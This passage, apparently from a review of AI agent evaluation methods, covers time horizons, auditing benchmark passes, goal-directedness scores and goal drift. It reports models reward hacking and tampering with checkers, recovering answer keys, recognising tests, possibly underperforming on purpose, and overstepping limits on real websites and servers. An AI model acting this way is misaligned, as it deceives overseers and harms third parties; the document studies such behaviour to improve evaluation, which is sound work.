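The analysis assumes, among other things, that the tasks represent real work and that the human times mean the same thing throughout. It covers tasks of up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty levels off again, a modest improvement could extend a model's horizon from a week to several months. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall while models continue to improve. Human time may also predict success poorly in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite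 weak links between the two in video understanding and in a broad set of economically relevant tasks.

### Horizons on real work

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents finish tasks for their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how success changed between March and October 2026:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
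| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If the typical tasks in the two rows took about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve of METR's form through the October figures crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours, which is about one-eighteenth of a working week.

Much of that gap could come from differences in how quickly the humans worked. OpenAI's researchers know their own code and experiments, and a factor of 18 is at the top of the range METR found between contractors' and maintainers' times. The rest may come from messier work or from requests that were ambiguous or impossible. The comparison also sets results from whatever agents the researchers used against METR's figure for a single leading model.

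The same calculation gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March, so on OpenAI's work it doubled roughly every five months, but the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are uncertain because each curve is based on only two points and 80% lies well outside the range of the data. However, Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for flawed requests and broken tools, and at 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's chart gave lengths 33 and 41 times as long, and he finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

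Naam takes this as evidence that the charts are badly misleading about real work. They are misleading for anyone who reads a horizon as the length of job they can safely hand over. But OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so progress has been fast outside benchmarks too. Progress has been slower toward the reliability people need before they can stop checking the work. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

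Success rates vary widely with the kind of work, even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models, so an average over all three would be a poor predictor of success in any one of them.

GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers long tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to finance and law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first in November 2026 with 12%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6% and every model scored zero in law. The eight-hour limit on each task applies to the agent's running time, so the scores do not convert into horizons. SemiAnalysis attributes part of Opus's and Astra's low scores to safety filters. With the three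 affected fields removed, Astra came first.

### What a horizon shows about planning

A long horizon is good evidence that an agent can sustain work on a task. METR's longer tasks are hard to split into independent pieces, so the agent has to choose an order of work, remember what it has tried and change its approach when something fails. An agent that could do none of this would be unlikely to finish many tasks that take a skilled person a day.

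But the horizon can grow without any improvement in planning. By the compounding formula, halving the rate of slips doubles how many steps an agent completes, even if its plans stay the same. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth up to 2025 mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Horizons also depend on the harness and the token budget, as AISI found on its hacking tasks.

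The time a person takes to finish a task includes reading, typing and learning unfamiliar software as well as planning. One HCAST task, which takes a person nine minutes, is to repair the input files for a molecular simulation program. A model that already knows the file format can skip much of that work. The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi is a more extreme case. A person making one move a second would need 12 days to solve it, but GPT-4.1 mini solved it by following a supplied rule, with almost no planning.

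An evaluator could separate planning from other limits by measuring the same agent's horizon twice, once with only the task and once with a sound plan supplied, using the original human times for both. If the plan raised the horizon from two hours to eight, planning would be a major limit on what the agent can finish. If the horizon stayed near two hours, the evaluator should check whether execution, missing knowledge or the harness is limiting the agent.

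## Checking that successes and failures are real

When METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gave a horizon of about 11 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. To find out whether cheating has affected a score, an evaluator has to check the verdicts on individual runs, mostly by reading transcripts.

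### Sorting runs into four groups

The program that scores a run can wrongly pass it or wrongly fail it, so an audit needs four groups:

| Group | Typical signs in the transcript | Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Earned success | The agent's permitted actions lead to the result | It compares flights and hotels, pays and receives a valid booking |
| Unearned success | The answer appears without the work, the agent tampers with the check, or the check accepts a wrong or empty result | It finds the test's answer key online and books the trip listed there |
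| Real failure | The tools worked and the information was available, but the agent made a mistake or gave up | It enters the wrong hotel dates |
| Failure caused by the test | A tool crashes, the task has no solution, or the check rejects a correct result | It books one of two equally cheap hotels, and the checker accepts only the other |

A success can be false even when the agent didn't cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an agent whose code for real software projects often passed every test but very rarely passed human review.

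Checking whether a run really succeeded or failed requires a complete record. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends logging what the agent starts with, what it does and what it produces, along with the grader's input, scoring rules and decision. Without the grader's part of the record, a reader can't tell a wrong answer from a right one that the grader misread.

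Some runs are still hard to classify as successes or failures. When Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded a ticket so that it could change the flights, the benchmark marked the run as a failure. The failure may have been real, or the benchmark may have caused it. An evaluator should therefore write down what is allowed before reading any transcripts.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Many wrong verdicts come from the design of the benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of such faults, organized around two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the check passes if and only if the agent has completed the task. A third part of the checklist covers reporting, such as whether developers disclose known flaws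 and give baselines.

Of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers assessed, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Some of the faults changed scores a great deal:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some tasks count as solved if the database stays unchanged | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
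| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| CVE-Bench | A log entry counts as a successful attack even if the attack did not work | Scores 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The checks accept irrelevant extra text and some empty replies | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
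| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed since the benchmark came out | One agent's score 28 points too low |

In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are intentionally impossible. A customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. Because a refusal leaves the database unchanged, an agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks. It beat the GPT-4o agent, which scored 35% on the full set.

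An agent can still earn a pass on those tasks by looking up the ticket, finding the rule and explaining the refusal, but evaluators have to read the transcript to distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. The problem is much smaller in the shop tasks, of which 6% are impossible, so GPT-4o's score of 61% there is more trustworthy than its airline score.

### Which checks to run first

The easiest test is to run every task with an agent that does nothing. If the agent passes a task, that task needs a stricter checker. Next, the evaluator runs a reference solution for each task, which should always pass. If one fails, the task or its checker is broken. Neither test requires reading transcripts.

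The evaluator can then look for odd patterns across agents. If every agent fails an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if weak agents pass a hard task, it may have a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently succeeded at one kind of attack in CVE-Bench and traced this to a server that the agents could reach directly. Blocking that access lowered success rates by 10%.

The last step is to read a random sample of passes as well as failures, since reading only the failures can't reveal an unearned pass. The sample has to be fairly large, because an evaluator who reads 30 passes and finds none unearned can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 10% of all passes are unearned.

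When there are thousands of transcripts, language models can do the first reading. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that model judges were highly effective at spotting clear-cut cheating on programming problems, and that extra hidden tests added little. People still have to review what the model flags in less clear cases. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that METR's model-based monitor raised many false alarms.

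METR also compared the monitor with a search for suspiciously high scores on one set of runs. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating. The monitor found two more, and the search found one more, so the monitor caught two of the search's three cases. If the monitor catches two thirds of all cases, the four it found imply a total of about six, one more than the two methods found together. This estimate rests on very few cases, and it would be too low if some cheating is hard for both methods to spot. Any evaluator with two independent methods can make the same estimate.

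### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) did this kind of reading on a large scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They then used a language-model tool to search transcripts from four of the benchmarks and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

The researchers found that some successes were unearned. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents came across the correct answers online in eight cases. On two tests of scientific computing, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass. The researchers also found from the transcripts that τ-bench's official examples overlapped with its test tasks. They had already run the agent that used those examples, so they discarded its results.

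They also found many failures that the test itself may have caused. On three benchmarks, agents met at least one technical barrier, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in about 40% of failed tasks. That is an upper limit on the share of failures these barriers caused, because an agent can meet a barrier and fail for another reason. Agents also recover from technical trouble, since almost every run on the two scientific tests contained a failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded. To be confident that a barrier caused a failure, an evaluator has to remove it and run the task again.

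Instructions can cause failures too. The AssistantBench prompt includes an instruction not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right answer but withheld it because it was unsure. Whether that is a real failure depends on whether the test is meant to reward caution.

Real failures can also differ in ways that the score doesn't show. An agent that books a flight with the wrong credit card costs the traveller money, but it gets the same zero as an agent that declines to answer.

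### How often models cheat

An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it satisfies the checker by exploiting a flaw or breaking a rule instead of doing the task. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, distinguishes between finding a solution the agent should not have had and fooling the grader. In its 2025 review of its own tests, successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 software repair tasks with code that satisfied the tests but would not have fixed the problem. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

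In METR's 2025 results, the rate of cheating varied widely by task. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on the HCAST tasks and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, including every run of one RE-Bench task. The RE-Bench tasks were harder, and the model could see the whole scoring program.

Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference on one task reported in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in the same share when the prompt said "Please do not cheat". The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended. With only 20 runs for each prompt, that increase could easily be due to chance.

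When a task can be solved honestly, it is often hard to prove that a model passed by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests in programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The agent is told to follow the specification when the two conflict, so it can pass only by cheating. For the software repair tasks, the researchers ran the original solution and an empty one on each altered task, and removed the task if either passed.

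GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs in which one expected test result had been changed, but on only 2.9% of short programming problems altered in the same way. When the tests for the short problems contradicted each other, it cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt and 1% under the strictest. The strictest prompt included an instruction to stop and explain any flawed tests. Under the loosest, the model had to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the cheating may have been a response to conflicting instructions. However, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt no longer mentioned passing the tests.

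On the repair tasks, giving models a formal way to hand the problem to a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on repair tasks, so a monitor that works well on simple tasks may miss much of the cheating on realistic ones.

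Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a tracker that measures cheating by agents across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan argues that even a small rate adds up when agents have many chances to cheat each day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At 0.8% per chance, an agent with 100 independent chances would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than scenarios built to measure cheating, so these rates are better for comparing models than for predicting how often one will cheat at work.

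AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes attempted to cheat on hacking tasks, with no clear trend as models became more capable. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested in its ReAct harness. By December, an OpenAI model had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker. The tests differ, but the contrast suggests that training can change this behaviour quickly.

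Most passes on a well-known benchmark can still be unearned. Rogero cites an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where the agent had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

### Too much goal pursuit, or a different goal?

An agent that cheats may be pursuing the user's goal too hard and ignoring the limits on how to reach it. Or it may be pursuing a passing score, regardless of what the user wants. Most tests can't distinguish these explanations, because passing normally serves both goals.

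To tell whether an agent is pursuing the user's goal too hard or pursuing the score, an evaluator can make the two goals conflict and ensure that the agent knows it. Suppose the Lisbon agent learns that the checker accepts only a Friday flight, but the traveller has just written that she can't leave before Saturday. An agent pursuing the score would book the Friday flight, while one pursuing her goal too hard might break a rule to get her a cheap Saturday flight.

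Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users wanted and what the grader would reward, then observed what it did when the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and this preference grew as training progressed. METR's evidence on o3 fits this result. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of the model's cheating plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

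ImpossibleBench supports the same conclusion, since every pass violates the specification that the user prioritized. But GPT-5 cheated far less when it could hand the task to a person, and a model aiming only to pass would have had no reason to hand it over. Some of its cheating probably happened because it had no acceptable way to stop.

Other incidents look more like excessive pursuit of the assigned goal. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one case in which Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's online analysis tool, then exploited a flaw in the university's server to finish the calculations its task required. The model was still pursuing its assigned goal, but it overstepped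 the limits on how to reach it.

### Keeping the test away from real systems

The October report also gives a good reason to isolate tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and an unreleased model submitted a real government form. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations and moved some public tests offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

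Telling the model that it is isolated is not enough. In earlier cybersecurity tests, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the models to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

A broken task can increase the risk that an agent acts outside its test environment. AISI once accidentally set an impossible hacking task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt failed because AISI had secured those systems. Evaluators should therefore test the environment's isolation themselves before a run. Isolation also protects the score, because an agent without internet access can't look up the answers.

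### When a model recognises a test or holds back

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a low cheating rate on the test would be weaker evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. Recognising the test can also inflate a model's score. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and tried to recover the answer key. Anthropic found 18 such attempts, two of which succeeded.

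Evaluators check whether a model recognises tests by counting how often its written reasoning mentions being tested. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it much less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it. METR, which could read Sol's raw reasoning, saw it reason about the evaluation environment and observed substantial awareness of its situation.

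The absence of any mention of cheating in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that it didn't cheat. AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning. When AISI questioned them afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

If a model behaves much worse in records of real use than in comparable tests, one likely reason is that it recognises when it is being tested. This comparison does not depend on what the model writes about tests. The research organisation Transluce looked for misleading claims of success and attempts to weaken review in real coding sessions, and Rogero reports that nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases.

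Deliberate underperformance casts doubt only on a model's failures. Experiments with password-locked models showed that training on correct demonstrations can recover hidden performance. For GPT-5, METR had a language model review its reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the model gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR compared its findings with other benchmark scores from OpenAI and with the long-term trend.

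All of this depends on the developer's cooperation and on reasoning that the developer has not trained to look harmless. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoids such training and that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. METR says it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Transcripts that show no misbehaviour are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the developer trained the model.

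### Correcting a score

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs. An audit finds that 9 of the passes were unearned and that the test caused 6 of the 40 failures. That leaves 51 earned successes and 34 real failures. The score depends on how the evaluator counts the other 15 runs:

| Unearned passes | Failures caused by the test | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | Count as failures | 60/100 | 60% |
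| Count as failures | Count as failures | 51/100 | 51% |
| Count as failures | Leave out | 51/94 | 54% |
| Leave out | Leave out | 51/85 | 60% |
| Count as successes | Leave out | 60/94 | 64% |

Leaving out all 15 runs brings the score back to exactly 60%, but this assumes the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. That is doubtful for the unearned passes, since an agent may cheat because it can't solve a task honestly. Leaving out cheating runs can also remove the most informative tasks, and METR lost all its data on several long tasks that way. The most defensible single figure here is 54%, which counts unearned passes as failures and leaves out the failures caused by the test.

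The agent's legitimate success rate over the 100 runs could be anywhere from 51% to 66%, depending on how many of the 15 runs with faulty tasks it would have passed if the tasks had been sound. The evaluator can narrow that range by repairing those tasks and running them again. The report should give the size of all four groups and the number of failed runs in which the agent tried to cheat, since the 9 unearned passes include only the attempts that worked.

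## Testing whether a model uses its abilities for the goal it was given

The Lisbon agent that always booked a valid trip for 880 euros had a success rate of 100%, although the same model could have saved 150 euros by comparing more hotels. To measure such a shortfall, an evaluator needs to estimate how well the model could do if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues predict each model's result on a whole task from its own results on the separate parts, then compare that prediction with its actual result. If they compared it with a perfect player instead, a weak model would seem to be holding back even when it was using all its abilities.

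### A score that allows for ability

Their measure of goal-directedness is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random).

R_actual is the model's average result on the task, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_full is the expected result if the model fully used its measured abilities.

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, the model should reach 18 cm if it fully uses its abilities, and it actually builds a tower of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 0.67. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 means the evaluator underestimated the model's abilities.

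A model that builds a poor tower can still score 1 if it did as well as its abilities allow. The Lisbon agent scores low because it could have done much better. If a randomly chosen valid trip costs 890 euros and the agent could have found one for 730, then booking one for 880 saves only 10 of a possible 160 euros, for a score of 0.06.

### Building towers from blocks of unknown height

Everitt and colleagues tested this in a version of Blocksworld in which each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If the model measures each block once, a 9 cm block looks taller than a 10 cm block about 23% of the time. If it averages nine readings of each block, that falls to about 1%.

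The models had four main tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower of two | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
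| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers | The same three, plus building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All five |

In Plan and Execute, the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

To calculate R_full for Information Gathering, the researchers first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the larger task 10,000 times. Each simulation took the true heights from one of the model's actual runs, added one of the recorded errors to each height, and picked the two blocks that now looked tallest. R_full is the average true height of those pairs, and R_random is the average for pairs picked at random.

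The simulations for the other tasks have more steps. For Cognitive Effort, the simulated model considers only as many arrangements as the real model could list, and it makes the real model's typical errors when comparing them.

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model on every task with 30 seeds, using three, four and five blocks. They left out runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100.

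Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. They seemed to fall a little short in Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the shortfall was within the margin of error. Several models reached full goal-directedness in Cognitive Effort, where they only had to think and answer.

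Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again. It did not, and built a poor pair of towers.

Taking fewer readings can also be sensible. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of four blocks once, took three more readings of the two that looked tallest, and built the best possible tower. It did not need the exact heights of the other two. The score does not penalize this because it depends on the finished tower, not the number of readings.

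Goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built requested arrangements almost perfectly but did no better than the other models at Plan and Execute, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes in Plan and Execute, but they scored high because they made about as many as would be expected from their separate abilities.

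The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the four tasks all use blocks and share several subtasks, so the agreement is weak evidence that the pattern would hold for tasks like booking trips or repairing software. Everitt and colleagues would ideally like hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

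### Does a low score mean a lack of effort?

Models often do worse as a conversation gets longer, so a low score could have a cause other than lack of effort. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to do the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

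However, leading a model through the subtasks also shows it what to do next. The method assumes that a model already knows how the subtasks fit together, because otherwise a low score could reflect poor planning. In the transcripts, the models nearly always had the right approach, but in three of the four tasks, some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

Newer work gives more reason to worry about this assumption. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports that the gap between knowing and doing was the main source of error for every strong system it tested, including a reasoning model. Some errors came from failing to combine facts, others from irrelevant cues or a badly chosen next subgoal. None of these errors clearly shows a lack of effort, but all of them would lower a goal-directedness score. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about measuring again is better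 evidence of a lack of effort, because the model identified the right step but did not take it.

The method also assumes that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones, so that a model shows its full ability on them. This assumption is doubtful for measuring tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash once submitted an estimate after three readings, although it could have taken any number. Thirty readings would have cut its typical error by about two thirds. If a model uses less than its full ability on the small task too, R_full is too low and the goal-directedness score is too high. A score of 1 may therefore mean only that the model used as much of its ability on the large task as on the small one.

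Everitt and colleagues use the number of readings in the small task as a second measure of goal-directedness, which makes sense only if models differ in effort on that task. They also accept that a large task might motivate a model more than a small one, and adjusted their prompts to limit this effect.

Small errors in R_full can change the score a lot, because the gap between random and full performance is only a few centimetres. In the invented example, lowering R_full from 18 to 17.5 cm raises the score from 0.67 to 0.8.

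A third difficulty is that training may have given the model a competing goal. Developers may train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring every block twenty times. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to give short answers even when the user asked for more, and suggests that training against long answers may be the reason. Everitt and colleagues compare this with people, who always weigh a task against background goals such as saving energy. In their view, the score still shows how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt, even if it has other goals.

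An evaluator could test whether a preference for brevity causes the problem by letting the model request twenty readings with one command. If the towers then improved a lot, the model had probably been avoiding long runs of repeated actions rather than neglecting accuracy as such.

### Encouragement and discouragement

If models hold back, encouragement might help. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in one version of the Information Gathering task, and told it that its answer didn't matter in another. The model built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did far worse than it should have managed given its measured abilities. The researchers report this test for only one model and one task.

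*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten motivational additions to prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with tasks from programming to creative writing. The additions included a promise of a $1,000 reward and a warning that the task was probably too hard and that effort would make no real difference. Discouraging prompts reliably led to shorter and worse answers, while encouraging ones helped only some models.

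This asymmetry does not necessarily show that models lose motivation as people do. A user who writes that effort is pointless has in effect asked for less effort, so a model that writes a short answer may be following the user's wishes. The encouraging prompts could also increase effort less if the models' effort was already fairly high.

Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. Higher ratings went with better answers (correlations of 0.33 to 0.41). But a model might rate programming high and endless counting low because it is better at programming, so the correlations don't show that motivation improved the answers.

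### Persistence in people and models

Psychologists often measure motivation by how long people persist. In a progressive ratio task, a person has to do more and more work for the same reward, and the psychologist records when they stop. In another test, people try to make words from sets of letters, some of which have no solution.

Everitt and colleagues built a similar test for models. The model has to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapses when it reaches a preset height, and the model can then rebuild it or give up. The models' readiness to rebuild matched their goal-directedness scores, except among the Gemini models. Ranking the models by how many readings they took to estimate a single height also gave a similar order, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

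Persistence is harder to interpret in a model than in a person. Some of the weaker models got stuck requesting the same measurement over and over, which looks like determination if the evaluator only counts actions. Persisting with an impossible task can also lead an agent to cheat.

Models may differ from people in other ways that affect such tests. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and models choose their own goals in a learning task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either kept using one solution they had found or performed poorly. Runs of the same model varied little.

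Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested persistence on tasks that a model can easily do. An agent might have to find 100 files of a certain kind in a software project, and a program counts each correct file only once. Because each file is easy to find, an agent that stops at 60 could probably have recognised more.

Two commercial agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks when the target was 50 items. When the target was 100, they completed only three of nine tasks in each condition. Because there were so few tasks, this result is compatible with success rates from about 7% to 70%.

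The researchers then changed the harness to find out why agents fell short. Before the changes, GPT-5.4 completed 31% of the tasks in one harness and 17% in the other. When it was prevented from stopping early, it was still unreliable on large targets because it kept submitting the same items. When the harness also tracked which items the model had submitted and which search pages it had seen, success rose to 69% and 78%. Much of the failure therefore came from losing track of progress rather than from stopping early. However, the improved harness did some of the work itself by skipping repeated items and moving the search to new pages.

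### The gap in newer models

Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Reasoning models now routinely use tools, so this is probably no longer much of an obstacle to testing them. Several studies from 2026 cover newer models, but they measure the gap between ability and behaviour differently.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) recorded how agents gathered information in a simulated world. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 3 models all scanned and measured early, then moved on to acting. GPT-5 mini spent a much larger share of its early steps on gathering information than the other three. Those three may have needed less information, or they may have stopped looking too soon. An evaluator would have to test the abilities separately, as in the tower tasks, to tell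 which.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated what agents had worked out about their surroundings from their answers to questions and measurements of their internal activity. What the agents had worked out was often more reliable than the actions that followed. Some failures therefore come from how an agent turns information into action, but the researchers say their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

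Many current models also have an effort setting, but an agent that uses more tokens on a higher setting is not necessarily using its abilities better. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents on a higher setting used far more tokens even on tasks they could already solve on a lower one, and sometimes failed tasks they had solved before.

### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

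In the tower tasks, a model may use too little of its ability from the start. An agent with goal drift starts well but gradually turns to something else during a long run. Drift can happen without outside pressure, as when the Lisbon agent keeps trying to get a discount code to work and stops looking for the cheapest trip. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes this as a failure of goal stability, in which a local obstacle displaces a larger goal that the model had represented correctly.

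*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures goal drift in an agent that manages the shares of a simulated investment fund over a series of quarters. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, sets the agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. Every company is either profitable and polluting or clean and less profitable, so the agent cannot serve both goals.

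In one version, news articles and emails push the agent towards the other goal. A pension trustee might complain about poor returns, but nobody directly tells the agent to change its goal. Once it buys the wrong shares, it receives praise for the new strategy.

In another version, the system prompt tells the agent to pursue profits until the fund reaches a certain size, then switch to reducing emissions. The agent has to notice when the fund has reached that size and sell its polluting shares. A third version combines the switch with the pressure.

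The main drift score is

drift = φ_baseline − φ_test,

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal. If it invests 80% this way in an undisturbed run and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. The score never goes below zero. A second score measures drift through inaction, as the extra share of the portfolio that is still in the wrong companies at the end.

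The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 20 seeds per condition. When they stated the goal plainly, drift under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Drift fell significantly in every case when they told the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other goal.

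That firm wording was not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing profits for 16 quarters, even without outside pressure. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch. But in the hardest condition, with 64 quarters of profit-seeking followed by pressure, its score for drift through inaction was 0.72, because it failed to sell many of the shares it already held.

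Sonnet always named the right goal when asked at the end which one it was following, so its failure to sell looks more like incomplete execution than a change of goal. The other models' stated goals drifted along with their investments, and GPT-4o mini's drifted the most.

The researchers tested four possible causes of drift after a switch:

- The instructions may have been too far back in the text. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token produced much less drift in nearly every case, so distance was not the main cause.
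- The portfolio may have become too complicated. Clearing the agent's history but leaving its shares in place removed the upward trend in drift, so complexity was not the main cause either.
- The agent may have been copying its earlier behaviour. When the researchers replaced its past replies with random sentences, drift rose with the number of replacements. An agent that copied those sentences could not trade at all, which counted as the maximum drift.
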